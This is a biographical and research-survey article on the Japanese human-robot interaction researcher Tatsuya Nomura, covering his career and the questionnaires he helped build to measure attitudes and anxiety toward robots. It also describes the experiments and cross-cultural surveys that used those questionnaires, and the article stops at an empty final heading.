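# Tatsuya Nomura: career and research on how people respond to robots

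## Education, early research and university posts

Tatsuya Nomura (野村竜也) is a professor at Ryukoku University in Japan who uses psychological methods, mainly questionnaires and experiments, to study how people think and feel about robots and behave toward them. He came to the subject from mathematics and engineering in the early 2000s, after working on search algorithms and the mathematical theory of living systems.

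Nomura works in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots act toward and communicate with each other. Much of it concerns communication robots, which talk or gesture with people in daily life, rather than industrial machines. Nomura, Kanda and colleagues start from the common expectation that such robots will work among us in *Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) における人の態度・不安・行動*, an article on people's attitudes, anxiety and behaviour. Engineers can judge a factory arm by its speed, precision and failure rate. A robot that greets museum visitors may do well on all of these and still fail because visitors keep away from it or expect it to understand more than it can. Such outcomes depend on what people believe and feel, which psychologists have long measured.

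Most of Nomura's later work uses the psychological scale, a set of questionnaire items whose summed answers measure one attitude or feeling. Each item might offer five answers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Before adding up the answers, the researcher reverses any item with the opposite wording, so that a 5 becomes a 1. Several items are better than one because a respondent may misread a single question or answer it carelessly. Before relying on the total, researchers check that people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, and that the total predicts something outside the questionnaire, such as how close a person will let a robot come.

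### Education and posts

Nomura holds a doctorate in engineering and the title of professor, according to *Welcome to Tatsuya Nomura's Home Page* (Nomura, 2004). Nomura also has a background in pure mathematics and in research related to commercial manufacturing, according to *Do robots need gender?* (2024), an interview in Ryukoku University's magazine *BEiNG*.

The dates of Nomura's university posts come from his entry in KAKEN, the public database of Japan's KAKENHI research grants. KAKEN takes a researcher's affiliation from each year's grant projects, so he may have started a post before the first year listed. In 2003 he was an associate professor in the Faculty of Management Information at Hannan University. From 2004 he held the same rank in Ryukoku University's Faculty of Science and Technology, and he was a professor there by 2012. Since 2020 KAKEN has listed him mainly in the Faculty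 of Advanced Science and Technology, where he belongs to the Intelligent Media Informatics course.

The Japanese version of Nomura's KAKEN entry, *野村 竜也*, shows a new title for his associate professorship from 2007 because Japan renamed the rank nationally that year, not because he was promoted. For 2009, both versions of the entry list his employer as 熊谷大学, almost certainly a misprint for 龍谷大学 (Ryukoku University), since the faculty and rank match those of the surrounding years.

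Nomura was also affiliated for a time with the Intelligent Robotics and Communication Laboratories of ATR (Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International), a research company near Kyoto. His article with colleagues on attitudes and anxiety lists him both there and at Ryukoku.

### Grants, workshops and a citation ranking

KAKEN lists nine grant projects for Nomura, who led four and joined five led by other researchers. The first is in social psychology, and all the later ones concern robots.

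| Fiscal years | Subject of the project | Leader and institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | How social properties emerge from individuals | Eiji Takagi, Saitama University |
| 2006–2007 | Measuring emotions and attitudes toward robots, and cultural influences on them | Nomura, Ryukoku University |
| 2009–2013 | Trust between people and robots | Michita Imai, Keio University |
| 2013–2015 | Robots that understand human relationships | Takayuki Kanda, ATR |
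| 2013–2016 | Robots to assist training that reduces social anxiety | Nomura, Ryukoku University |
| 2018–2021 | Mobile human-robot interaction and its design | Takayuki Kanda, Kyoto University |
| 2020–2021 | Gender and social ethics for a society shared with robots | Nomura, Ryukoku University |
| 2022–2023 | Gender theory for human-robot symbiosis | Nomura, Ryukoku University |
| 2024–2026 | Pilot study on social robots for suicide prevention | Sachie Yamada, Tokai University |

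The KAKEN database also lists 104 research products, but it often enters the same paper several times, so the number of separate works is lower. His page in an online computer science bibliography, *Tatsuya Nomura*, lists at least 74 papers between 1995 and 2025.

Three titles in that bibliography suggest that Nomura helped organise the field's main annual conference, the ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction: "HRI 2010 workshop 3: learning and adaptation of humans in HRI", "Robots with children: practices for human-robot symbiosis" (2011) and "Culture-aware robotics (CARs)" (2014). Workshop organisers at conferences of this kind normally write the summary in the proceedings. However, *Tatsuya Nomura* lists only authorship, so his role as organiser is an inference, and a weaker one for 2011 and 2014 because those titles do not mention a workshop.

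According to Ryukoku University, Stanford University and Elsevier ranked Nomura in the top 2% of the world's most influential researchers in 2022. A group around John Ioannidis at Stanford compiles the ranking from Scopus, Elsevier's citation database, by combining six numbers for each scientist. The first two are total citations and the h-index, the largest number h such that h of the scientist's papers have at least h citations each. The third is a version of the h-index that divides credit among co-authors. The other three count citations to papers on which the scientist was the only author, the only or first author, and the only, first or last author. The compilers put each number on a logarithmic scale, divide it by the highest value any scientist reached, and add the six results.

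The list includes the 100,000 scientists with the highest totals and others in the top 2% of their subfield, so the percentage largely compares specialists with each other. One version covers citations over a whole career and another covers a single year. Ryukoku University does not specify which version included Nomura. In either case, a high place means that other researchers cite the work often. They may cite it because they are using a questionnaire or criticising it.

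### Fuzzy rules and genetic algorithms

Nomura's research in the 1990s dealt with fuzzy rules and had little to do with psychology. Unlike an ordinary if-then rule, which either applies or does not, a fuzzy rule applies to a degree between 0 and 1. For example, a room at 24 degrees might count as "warm" to the degree 0.6, and a controller would then follow the rule "if the room is warm, cool it" to that extent. The practical difficulty is finding good rules.

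Nomura and Miyoshi applied a genetic algorithm to the problem in a 1995 workshop paper, *Numerical Coding and Unfair Average Crossover in GA for Fuzzy Rule Extraction*. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, each coded as a string called a chromosome. It discards the worse candidates and breeds new ones from the better ones, combining two parents in a step called crossover. The book version, published under the same title (Nomura and Miyoshi, 1996), cites textbooks of quantitative genetics, which studies how traits such as height vary across a population and pass to the next generation. The next piece of work also considered whole populations instead of single individuals.

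Nomura (1997), in *An Analysis on Crossovers for Real Number Chromosomes in an Infinite Population*, examined how crossover changes a population whose chromosomes consist of real numbers. Most theory at the time covered chromosomes that were fixed-length strings of zeros and ones. A population of fixed size then has a finite number of possible states, so mathematicians could treat a genetic algorithm as a finite Markov chain, a process that moves among those states with probabilities that depend only on the present one. This approach doesn't work for real numbers, because the possible states are uncountable. Nomura instead assumed an infinitely large population and described it by a probability distribution. Crossover then turns one distribution into another, and it is possible to work out which properties of the distribution stay the same. Nomura applied this framework to various crossover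 methods that others had proposed.

A simple example, worked out here for illustration, shows what such an analysis can reveal. Suppose each child is the average of two parents drawn independently from a population with mean μ and variance σ². The children have the same mean, but their variance is σ²/2, and after ten generations it is σ²/1024. The population shrinks towards its mean without any selection, regardless of where the best solution lies. If the child is instead wx + (1 − w)y, where x and y are the parents and w is a fixed weight, the variance becomes (w² + (1 − w)²)σ². With w = 1.5 this is 2.5σ², so the population spreads out.

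Such results are exact because they assume an infinite population, which removes random sampling error. This assumption is also their main limitation, since a real program may work with a hundred candidates, where chance matters a good deal. Nomura published a further analysis in the journal *Evolutionary Computation* in 2001, this time on methods that combine two parents.

The bibliography *Tatsuya Nomura* lists three works from 1997 to 1999 whose titles concern how groups of robots might learn to act together, without a human partner. Such lists sometimes merge people who share a name, so these works may not all be his.

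### Living systems and groups of people

From about 2000 Nomura worked on autopoiesis, the idea that a living system produces itself. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term. Their standard example is the cell, which makes the molecules of its own membrane and machinery, and these in turn keep the production going. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann later applied the idea to society, which he described as a system of communications that produce further communications.

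This helps to explain why Nomura (2000), *A Review on Mathematical Description of Autopoiesis*, appeared in *The Japanese Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, which belongs to the Japanese Group Dynamics Association. The article first reviews the theory of autopoiesis and its reception in areas near social psychology. It then attributes the difficulty of understanding the theory to "outer observationism", a term that Nomura defines there. The name suggests the habit of describing a system from outside. In a conventional model, an observer first decides what the parts, inputs and outputs are, whereas an autopoietic system is supposed to draw its own boundary. The rest of the article presents some mathematical models and discusses their problems and what a mathematical description could offer social psychology.

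In his own attempts at such a description, Nomura used category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the mappings between them. He published one paper in 2001 and another in 2007. The second compared autopoiesis with the (M,R) systems of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, in which M stands for metabolism and R for repair. Researchers had noted that both theories treat an organism as closed, meaning that it generates the processes on which it depends. Nomura argued that the two theories require different kinds of closure and tried to state the difference algebraically. By 2007 he was also publishing regularly on robots, so his mathematical and psychological work overlapped for several years.

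Nomura's first documented project in social psychology, led by Takagi, ran from 2003 to 2005. It examined the link between micro and macro levels, or how trust, cooperation or social order in a group can arise from the conduct of individuals. Nomura's contribution drew on the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory, which considers whether the attitudes among a person (P), another person (O) and an object or issue (X) fit together. If P likes O and both like X, they do. If P likes O but the two disagree about X, the situation is uncomfortable and P has a reason to change one attitude or the other. If each of the three relations is marked plus or minus, the triad is balanced when the product of the signs is plus, as it is in four of the eight possible combinations.

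KAKEN lists a 2004 conference paper by Nomura that combined Heider's theory with a finite Markov chain. Such a chain could not be used in the 1997 work because the chromosomes there were real numbers. It suits attitudes that are either positive or negative, because a group then has a finite number of states and a model can assign probabilities to the moves between them. Two 2006 papers extended the approach to how such attitudes and people's decisions affect each other, again using only analysis and simulation.

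### The move to human-robot interaction

In 2003 Nomura published two papers on artificial agents in mental therapy, one about artificial emotions and the other about "double bind" situations, in which a person receives contradictory messages. Both preceded the balance-theory papers, and KAKEN lists Nomura at Hannan that year. In 2005 he published on people's assumptions about robots and on the opinions of visitors at a robot exhibition. A questionnaire on negative attitudes toward robots, developed with Takayuki Kanda of ATR and others, followed in 2006.

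Nomura has spoken more about why social research on robots is necessary than about why he left his earlier subjects. In his 2024 interview with Ryukoku University, he argues that work on robots and AI requires knowledge from all academic disciplines, because the difficulties around them are those of human society: "Thinking about robots is connected to thinking about people." He also says that engineers and scientists once felt free to ignore social issues, but that this time has passed. These later views do not explain why he changed subjects twenty years earlier.

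The review of 2000 was already addressed to social psychologists, three years before the Takagi project began, so the project cannot have been the source of Nomura's interest in their field. In his work on crossover, autopoiesis and balance theory, Nomura looked for formal descriptions of systems with many interacting parts, and the systems came gradually closer to human society. This progression need not have been planned, since a new post or a chance collaboration could have produced much the same list of titles. The questionnaires and experiments that followed also required answers and behaviour from actual people, which the formal models had not.

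## Work with Takayuki Kanda at ATR on measuring attitudes

Takayuki Kanda, a robotics researcher, worked at ATR's Intelligent Robotics and Communication Laboratories during the main years of his collaboration with Nomura and had moved to Kyoto University by 2018. In 2001 Kanda and two colleagues had people interact with a humanoid robot and then rate it on pairs of opposite adjectives. According to Nomura's 2009 review, *Exploration of Factors Influencing Social Acceptance of Robots*, they concluded that cooperative behaviour by the robot was important to the impression it made.

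The robot was Robovie, which the ATR laboratory built for research on communication robots. It stood 120 cm tall, weighed about 40 kg and moved on wheels. It had two arms, a head, movable eyes, two microphones and touch sensors over its whole body. The adjective ratings recorded what people thought of Robovie after meeting it. Nomura and Kanda wanted to measure how people felt about robots beforehand, and to find out whether those feelings affected how people behaved.

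Nomura's publications list ATR as a second affiliation, alongside Ryukoku, from at least December 2006 until December 2011, when Nomura, Suzuki and colleagues (2011) published *Attitudes toward robots and factors influencing them*. The position's terms and exact dates are undocumented. According to KAKEN, Kanda was co-investigator on the grant project about emotions and attitudes toward robots that Nomura led in 2006 and 2007.

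The group also included Tomohiro Suzuki and Kensuke Kato. In 2006 Suzuki was at Toyo University and held a fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, while Kato was at Osaka University. Both co-wrote the papers that introduced the group's two questionnaires, and Suzuki also co-wrote the paper on its first laboratory experiment. How the four divided the work is undocumented.

### From robot anxiety to negative attitudes

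Nomura and Kanda first set out to measure anxiety. In a 2003 conference paper, they proposed the concept of "robot anxiety" by analogy with computer anxiety, which educational psychologists had studied in connection with computer literacy.

The group began with a pilot survey in which people wrote about robots in their own words, so the researchers did not have to guess people's worries. They then drew up 32 candidate items, had psychologists check them and ran a pretest. *Measurement of negative attitudes toward robots* (2006) reports that they developed the final scale from the answers of 263 Japanese university students and checked its validity and reliability on another 240.

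They chose the final items by factor analysis, which uses the correlations between all pairs of items to identify a few underlying factors that could explain them. If people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with two others, the three probably share a factor. Researchers usually drop items that fit no factor or more than one. Fourteen of the 32 items remained, in three groups.

The work had started from anxiety, but these items turned out to measure negative attitudes. An attitude is a fairly stable readiness to react to something in a certain way, whereas anxiety is an emotion. Someone can calmly believe that robots will one day dominate society, while a person who doesn't believe this can still feel nervous when a robot rolls up and speaks. The 14 items became the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS), and the group developed a separate questionnaire for anxiety. By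 the time of *Psychology in human-robot communication* (2004), the group was working on both scales.

The 11-item Robot Anxiety Scale followed in 2006. It measures robot anxiety, defined as anxiety or fear that keeps a person from interacting with robots that communicate in daily life, especially one to one. Its three subscales cover worry about the robot's ability to converse, about how it will behave, and about talking with it.

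The HRI Scale Database's page *Robot Anxiety Scale (RAS)* rates the scale at 69%, because its developers' paper met nine of 13 guidelines for reporting a new questionnaire. Three of the four unmet guidelines concern how the developers generated and discarded items. According to the database, the 2003 paper reported the item development, so the rating depends partly on where the group published the details.

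### The three subscales of the NARS

Respondents rate their agreement with each of the 14 items from 1 to 5. The table paraphrases the English version that Nomura, Kanda and colleagues printed in *Exploratory Investigation into Influence of Negative Attitudes toward Robots on Human-Robot Interaction* (2006). A second translator had translated the English back into Japanese to check it against the original.

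| Subscale | What the items state | Score range |
|---|---|---|
| S1: interaction with robots (6 items) | Unease about a job that involves using robots; nervousness about operating a robot in front of others; nervousness about standing in front of one; feeling paranoid when talking with one; dislike of robots or AI making judgements; the word "robot" means nothing to me | 6–30 |
| S2: social influence of robots (5 items) | Unease if robots really had emotions; something bad might happen if robots became living beings; something bad might happen if I depend on them too much; robots might be a bad influence on children; robots will dominate society | 5–25 |
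| S3: emotions in interaction (3 items, all reversed) | I would feel relaxed talking with robots; I could make friends with robots that had emotions; being with such robots is comforting | 3–15 |

A hypothetical respondent answers the S1 items 2, 1, 3, 2, 2 and 2, for a total of 12. The S2 answers are 4, 4, 3, 4 and 3, for a total of 18. The S3 items are favourable to robots, so their scores are reversed, and answers of 2, 3 and 2 become 4, 3 and 4, for a total of 11. Someone who chose "undecided" throughout would score 18, 15 and 9. This respondent is therefore fairly relaxed about dealing with a robot but uneasy about what robots may do to society and doubtful about emotional contact with them, a difference that a single total of 41 would not show.

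The group also tested how closely the items in each subscale correlate. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the average correlation between items and with the number of items. Many researchers want an alpha of at least 0.70. In a survey by Nomura and colleagues, 374 students answered every item, and alpha was 0.76 for S1, 0.65 for S2 and 0.74 for S3. If the items are treated as equally variable, the average correlations between them are about 0.34, 0.27 and 0.48. The S2 items correlate least, which is understandable because their topics range from children to living machines.

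The wording of the items could also explain the S3 result. The three S3 items are the only ones worded in favour of robots, and items worded in the same direction often correlate partly for that reason.

### Experiments with Robovie

Nomura, Kanda and Suzuki ran a first experiment with Robovie in the summer of 2003 and published it in 2006. The results gave some signs that negative attitudes affected behaviour, that men and women differed and that previous experience with real robots mattered. However, when the group used people's NARS scores to predict how close they stood and how quickly they responded, no regression model reached statistical significance.

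The group tried again in December 2005 with 38 Japanese university students, 22 men and 16 women, with an average age of 21. Each student filled in the NARS and a standard questionnaire on momentary anxiety, then entered a room alone with instructions to speak to Robovie. After the student spoke, or after 30 seconds of silence, the robot asked about a recent event. After the reply, or another 30 seconds, it said "Touch me." The session ended when the student touched it or after another 30 seconds.

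The researchers used video recordings to measure how far from the robot each student first stood, and how long each took to speak, to reply and to touch it. On average, men stopped 63 cm away and took 7.2 seconds to speak, while women stopped 68 cm away and took 6.4 seconds. Neither the behavioural measures nor the NARS scores differed significantly between the sexes, although men scored somewhat higher on social influence (p = 0.054).

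The researchers then used the subscales to predict each measure in the whole sample and separately in men and women. The table shows the significant relations. A coefficient of 0.36 means that a student one standard deviation above average on the subscale took 0.36 standard deviations longer, with any other subscales in the model held constant.

| Students in the analysis | Time measured | Subscale | Coefficient |
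|---|---|---|---|
| All (37) | Before speaking | Interaction | 0.36 |
| All (26) | Before touching | Social influence | −0.39 |
| Men (22) | Before speaking | Interaction | 0.65 |
| Men (15) | Before touching | Social influence | −0.63 |
| Men (15) | Before touching | Emotions | 0.54 |
| Women (15) | Before replying | Emotions | 0.53 |

The link between S1 and slowness to speak would be expected if negative attitudes lead people to avoid communication, and Nomura and colleagues took it as evidence that the scale can predict behaviour. The evidence is modest, since S1 explained only about a tenth of the variation in time before speaking in the whole sample. Contrary to the idea of avoidance, students more worried about the social influence of robots touched Robovie sooner, and no NARS model predicted distance.

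The gender findings are weaker still. Four measures and three samples gave 12 possible analyses, of which five produced a significant model, some with as few as 15 people. When a relation is significant among 22 men but not found among 15 women, the difference may be due to chance. To show that the sexes differ, the researchers needed to test the difference between the two coefficients directly, but they reported separate regressions instead.

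The researchers had expected students with negative attitudes toward interaction to avoid talking about their feelings. But the 21 students whose replies to Robovie expressed an emotion had slightly higher S1 scores than the 17 whose replies did not, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The group tentatively suggested that people who are anxious about communicating may say more about themselves to fill a gap in the conversation.

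Scores on the questionnaire on momentary anxiety had a correlation of 0.67 with S1 just before the students met the robot, but only 0.26 among 355 students who answered the same questionnaires in class. Nomura and colleagues inferred that attitudes toward robots change with the situation. Alternatively, S1 may partly measure how nervous a person is at the time, since three of its items are about feeling nervous or uneasy. If so, the two questionnaires separate attitudes from anxiety less cleanly than they appear to.

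### Adding the Robot Anxiety Scale

Nomura, Kanda and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction of Human Behavior in Human–Robot Interaction Using Psychological Scales*, used both questionnaires to predict behaviour in an experiment where participants met and greeted a robot, talked about themselves and had physical contact with it. This was almost certainly the December 2005 experiment, because the group sizes match and the model of how long women took before replying has the same coefficient (0.526) and share of variation explained (0.222) in both publications. The 2008 paper therefore extends the earlier analysis and does not independently confirm it.

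Adding the anxiety scores to the model of how long men took to speak raised the variation it explained from 29% to 47%, according to figures Nomura reproduced in the 2009 review. Men took longer if they were anxious about talking with robots (coefficient 0.53) or had negative attitudes toward interacting with them (0.50). The combined analysis also produced a model for distance, but only for women. Women who doubted the robot's ability to converse stood further away (0.59), while those worried about its social influence stood closer (−0.93).

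These models probably fit this sample better than they would fit new people, because a regression with few people per predictor can fit chance patterns in the sample. The model for men's time before touching explained 56% of the variation, but it used five predictors for 15 people, and no single predictor was significant at the 5% level. The result for men's time before speaking is the most convincing, because both predictors work in the expected direction and S1 had already predicted the same delay in the whole sample.

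### A test in Britain

The group had developed the NARS using only Japanese students. For *The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale and Reactions to Robot Behaviour* (2009), Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues gave the English version to 28 students and staff at the University of Hertfordshire, half of them women. After a reliability analysis, they removed the items stating that the word "robot" means nothing, that operating a robot in front of others would cause nervousness, and that robots will dominate society. The remaining 11 items had an alpha of 0.80 when added into one score.

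The items also fell into different groups. The researchers named the new subscales "future/social influence", "relational attitudes" and "actual interactions and situations". The relational group contained all three original S3 items and the item about unease if robots really had emotions, which the Japanese analysis had placed in S2. That item is worded against robots, so the direction of wording cannot fully explain why the S3 items group together.

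Syrdal and colleagues suggested that the three discarded items might reflect something specific to Japanese culture. If an item works differently in two countries, their average scores can differ even when attitudes do not. However, 28 people is a very small sample for sorting 11 items into groups, and the researchers called the new subscales tentative.

The same participants met a robot twice in a room furnished like a living room, and each time it brought them a pen. In one session it moved quickly and took little account of them, while in the other it slowed down near them, gave way and waited to be noticed. On average, participants rated the two styles about equally. But those with higher scores on the actual-interactions subscale felt less comfortable close to the robot in both sessions, with correlations of about 0.45. They also enjoyed the session with the considerate robot less, and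 tended to rate it as more autonomous and less predictable. The researchers thought its watching and waiting might have seemed intrusive.

The four NARS scores, five ratings and two robot styles allowed 40 correlations. Eight were significant, compared with about two expected by chance. The British study therefore suggests that the questionnaire measures something relevant to how people react to a robot, but it also gives reason to doubt that the three original subscales apply outside Japan.

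### Different versions and a replacement

Researchers have since used the name NARS for several different questionnaires. The University of Bologna and *Exploring Subjective Well-Being in Human-Machine Interaction*, a 2025 plan for a study of manufacturing workers, both describe it as having 17 items. The planned study uses only two of the three subscales. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) describes the scale as having only two subscales, one on interacting with robots and one on robots with human characteristics. It also mentions Portuguese and Polish versions and adaptations for avatars, chatbots and AI.

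Some adaptations change the scale considerably. The version in *When self-control is no longer a protective factor* has 11 items about AI, each with seven possible answers, so totals range from 11 to 77. One item is "I feel very nervous standing in front of a robot or AI", which makes sense for a robot like Robovie but much less sense for software without a body. The 11 items had an alpha of 0.85, but this shows only that people answered them consistently. Scores from different versions cannot be compared directly.

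Nomura later helped develop a possible replacement for the NARS. In *Attitudes Towards Robots Measure (ARM)*, Spatola, Wudarczyk, Nomura and colleagues (2023) criticised the NARS for the poor reliability of some items and the limited validity of its subscales, particularly across countries. They combined 111 items from six questionnaires, including the NARS, and gave them to 131 people. They removed one item from each of six near-duplicate pairs and kept the 48 most closely related items. A factor analysis of answers from another 260 people reduced these to 15, and the same structure gave acceptable results in a third sample of 171.

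The new subscales measure anxiety about robots, acceptance of them and the expectation that they will have human abilities. The measure therefore combines anxiety and attitudes in one questionnaire again, some 20 years after Nomura and Kanda began to separate them. It also covers favourable views, which the NARS records only through its three reversed items.

The HRI Scale Database's page *Attitudes Towards Robots Measure (ARM)* (2025) shows that two NARS items remain in the new measure, one about depending on robots too much and one about their influence on children, both worded as worries. Both come from S2, the subscale with the lowest alpha among the Japanese students, and they were the strongest items in the British social-influence group. The database rates the new measure at 77%, as it meets one more guideline than the Robot Anxiety Scale.

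### Use in 2026

Researchers still use the NARS despite the newer measure. Some use it to record participants' attitudes toward robots before an experiment begins. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants completed it before working alone with a robot, because their existing attitudes might affect how they responded. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) used a German version to find out whether an encounter with a humanoid robot changed people's attitudes. The 2005 results are a reason for caution when measuring change this way. If S1 scores rise with nervousness just before a person meets a robot, a lower score afterwards may mean only that the person has calmed down.

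*Point of View* (2026), a study of how perspective affects people's impressions of a robot, reports a regression much like those of 2006. Participants with higher S1 scores rated the robot as less sociable, and the model explained 39% of the variation in these ratings. S2 and S3 predicted nothing, and no subscale predicted how disturbing people found the robot. However, in *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, a study of robots as pets, S2 was related to how likeable and intelligent people found the robots overall, while the effect of S1 depended on the robot. The relevant subscale seems to depend on the robot and on what researchers ask about it.

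*Point of View* describes S1 as a measure of "situational anxiety". Nomura and Kanda had created a separate questionnaire for anxiety, but the correlation of 0.67 they found gives this description some support.

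## Surveys and field studies in Japan and other countries

Once the group had translated the NARS, Nomura and Kanda could test the common belief that Japanese people are unusually fond of robots. Writers have offered several explanations for this fondness, all of which assume that it exists. Some trace it to Buddhism, Confucianism or animism, the belief that objects as well as living things have souls. Others point to Japanese comics, in which a good robot may fight a human villain, whereas Western films more often set robots against humanity.

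### Comparisons using the NARS

Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, in *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (2005), gave the questionnaire to 24 Dutch people, 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands and 53 Japanese people. Most were university students. The groups differed significantly only on the social influence of robots, where the Japanese were the most worried. Judging from the published t-test, the gap between the Japanese and the Dutch was about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The researchers suggested that Japanese people see more of robots and so know more about their abilities and shortcomings. The Chinese group was small and lived in the Netherlands, so its answers are poor evidence about attitudes in China.

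Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) followed with a larger comparison, *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, which collected answers from 467 people in seven countries. They recruited 237 through universities and 230 through online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The table shows the average answer per item on a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher number means a more negative attitude.

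| Country | Participants | From Aibo communities | Interaction | Social influence | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 63% | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| United Kingdom | 58 | 50% | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 60% | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 32% | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 38% | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 55% | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
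| Mexico | 21 | 24% | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

Japan had the third least negative score on both interaction and social influence. It had the most negative score on emotions, but only the difference from Germany was statistically significant (p = 0.050). The greater worry about social influence found in the 2005 study did not reappear, and the Japanese and Dutch averages were almost the same. Bartneck and colleagues advised caution about the Mexican results because so few Mexicans took part.

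Members of Aibo communities were less negative on all three subscales, so the country averages partly reflect how many members each country's sample included. The paper also gives separate averages for members and non-members, but these are inconsistent with the overall figures. For example, the two Japanese averages for interaction are 3.23 and 2.07, but the overall Japanese average, which must fall between them, is given as 1.75.

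Among the community members, the 144 who had interacted with an Aibo were less negative about interacting with robots and about robots' social influence than the 86 who had not. Owning an Aibo made no further difference. The researchers concluded that contact reduces negative attitudes, but people who already like robots are more likely to seek out contact with them.

Questionnaires record only what people are willing and able to report, so in *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2009), MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho also gave Japanese and American university staff an implicit association test. This test infers associations from how quickly people sort items into categories. According to Nomura's 2009 review, the Japanese staff reported more positive attitudes, but the implicit test showed no difference between the countries. Both groups associated weapons more strongly with robots than with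 humans. MacDorman and colleagues argued that history, economic structure and government policy, among other things, explain the adoption of robots better than attitudes do.

### What people picture when they hear "robot"

These comparisons also depend on people in different countries having similar machines in mind. Nomura, Kanda and colleagues tested this in a 2008 study of about 750 university students in Japan, South Korea and the United States. The table shows some of the students' assumptions about a human-sized humanoid robot, using figures Nomura reproduced in the review.

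| Assumption about the robot | Japan | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acts fully autonomously | 34% | 8% | 14% |
| Its relationship with people is that of an equal | 32% | 9% | 16% |
| Its relationship with people is that of a tool | 22% | 38% | 33% |
| It has emotions equal to a human's | 19% | 4% | 11% |
| It has no emotions | 18% | 30% | 49% |

Korean students were also more likely than Japanese students to imagine robots in jobs where lives are at stake, such as hospital work, while Japanese students more often imagined them in education and welfare.

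Attitude scores are hard to interpret when respondents may be imagining different robots. If a Japanese and an American student both agree that they would feel nervous standing in front of a robot, the first may be imagining an independent being with feelings and the second a large tool, so the same answer would express different attitudes. Two students could also give different answers only because they are imagining different machines. The 2007 comparison has the same problem, because the Aibo community members probably had a robot dog in mind, while the other participants could imagine any kind of robot.

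Nomura concluded that the Korean and American students had both positive and negative images of robots, while the Japanese students held neither kind very strongly. This does not fit well with the idea that Japanese people love robots.

### The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire

Nomura next worked with Dag Sverre Syrdal and Kerstin Dautenhahn, whose British test of the NARS had cast doubt on some of its items. The three wanted a questionnaire that drew on the views of people in both Japan and Britain from the start. Its name, the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire, comes from an idea of the researcher Frédéric Kaplan. He argued that Western cultures treat creating a humanlike being as a transgression, as in Mary Shelley's novel, and that people in Japan have no such taboo and judge each invention on its merits.

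Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues began with open-ended questions. For *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome* (2011), they asked 130 people in Britain and 205 in Japan how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread. About 52% of the British respondents mentioned nothing negative, compared with 29% of the Japanese. Among the Japanese, 38% worried about harm to people's minds or social lives, compared with 13% of the British. However, when respondents named tasks that robots should not do, 71% of the British answers concerned work that needs human qualities such as empathy or judgement, compared with 41% of the Japanese answers. The Japanese were more likely to mention activities such as crime and war.

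The British sample probably favoured robots more than the general public does. The researchers recruited respondents through participants in other robot experiments, who passed the questionnaire on to friends, colleagues and classmates.

The group used the answers to write 30 statements about humanoid robots, each with seven possible responses from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements range from "Humanoid robots can make our lives easier" to one that calls developing such robots blasphemous. Nomura, Sugimoto and colleagues tried them out in a Japanese survey, reported in *Social acceptance of humanoid robots in Japan* (2012). Older people had more positive expectations of particular uses and a more favourable view of developers than younger people.

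In *The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire* (2013), Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn compared 146 Westerners with Japanese respondents of similar age and sex drawn from a survey of 1,000. The Westerners scored higher on general positive attitudes (4.97 against 4.29 out of 7) and trust in the robots' creators (4.56 against 3.88). The Japanese scored higher on objections of principle, such as blasphemy (3.06 against 2.55). Nationality accounted for about 11% of the variation in positive attitudes, 5% in trust and 8% in objections of principle. Both groups averaged 4.01 on fears about relationships between people.

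Kaplan's account implies that Westerners should object more to humanoid robots on principle, but here they objected less. The researchers still found some support for Kaplan in the correlations, which they considered more informative than the averages. Positive and negative attitudes had a correlation of −0.39 among Westerners and 0.01 in Japan. The researchers inferred that Westerners react to humanoid robots as such, whereas Japanese people judge each issue separately.

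A difference in how people answer questionnaires could produce the same pattern. Someone who tends to agree with any statement scores high on both the positive and the negative items, which weakens a negative correlation. If this habit was more common in the Japanese sample, the correlation there could be near zero even if attitudes had the same structure in both groups.

For *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK* (2015), Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn used one survey company to recruit 100 people in each country, half in their 20s and half in their 50s. The British had more negative feelings than the Japanese, which reversed the previous survey's main result. Nationality accounted for about 11% of the variation in these feelings. Expectations of robots did not differ overall between the countries, although British people in their 20s expected more than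 those in their 50s.

The sampling was better matched than before, but the subscales had also changed, because a new factor analysis produced three. The nine items on negative feelings included the view that developers should compensate accident victims, which a person who likes robots could easily hold. Nomura and colleagues cited a correlation of 0.66 between negative feelings and the NARS subscale on social influence as evidence that the new questionnaire is valid. Some correlation was inevitable, because five of the nine items closely resemble NARS items.

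Japanese participants appeared less favourable to robots than British or Western participants in 2011 and 2013, but more favourable in the 2014 survey. Recruitment and wording changed each time, and either may have affected the results as much as nationality did.

A survey on ethics adds to the doubts about Japanese enthusiasm for robots. *General Republics' Opinions on Robot Ethics* reports answers to open questions that Nomura put to 100 people each in Japan, the United States, Germany and France in early 2013. Only 6% of the Japanese failed to name a concrete ethical problem, compared with 21% to 27% in the other countries. As a solution, 52% of the Japanese proposed restricting robots, as did 43% of both the Americans and the Germans and 30% of the French. Concern about unemployment was most common among the French (36%) and least common among the Japanese (13%).

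### Animism and a comparison with Germany

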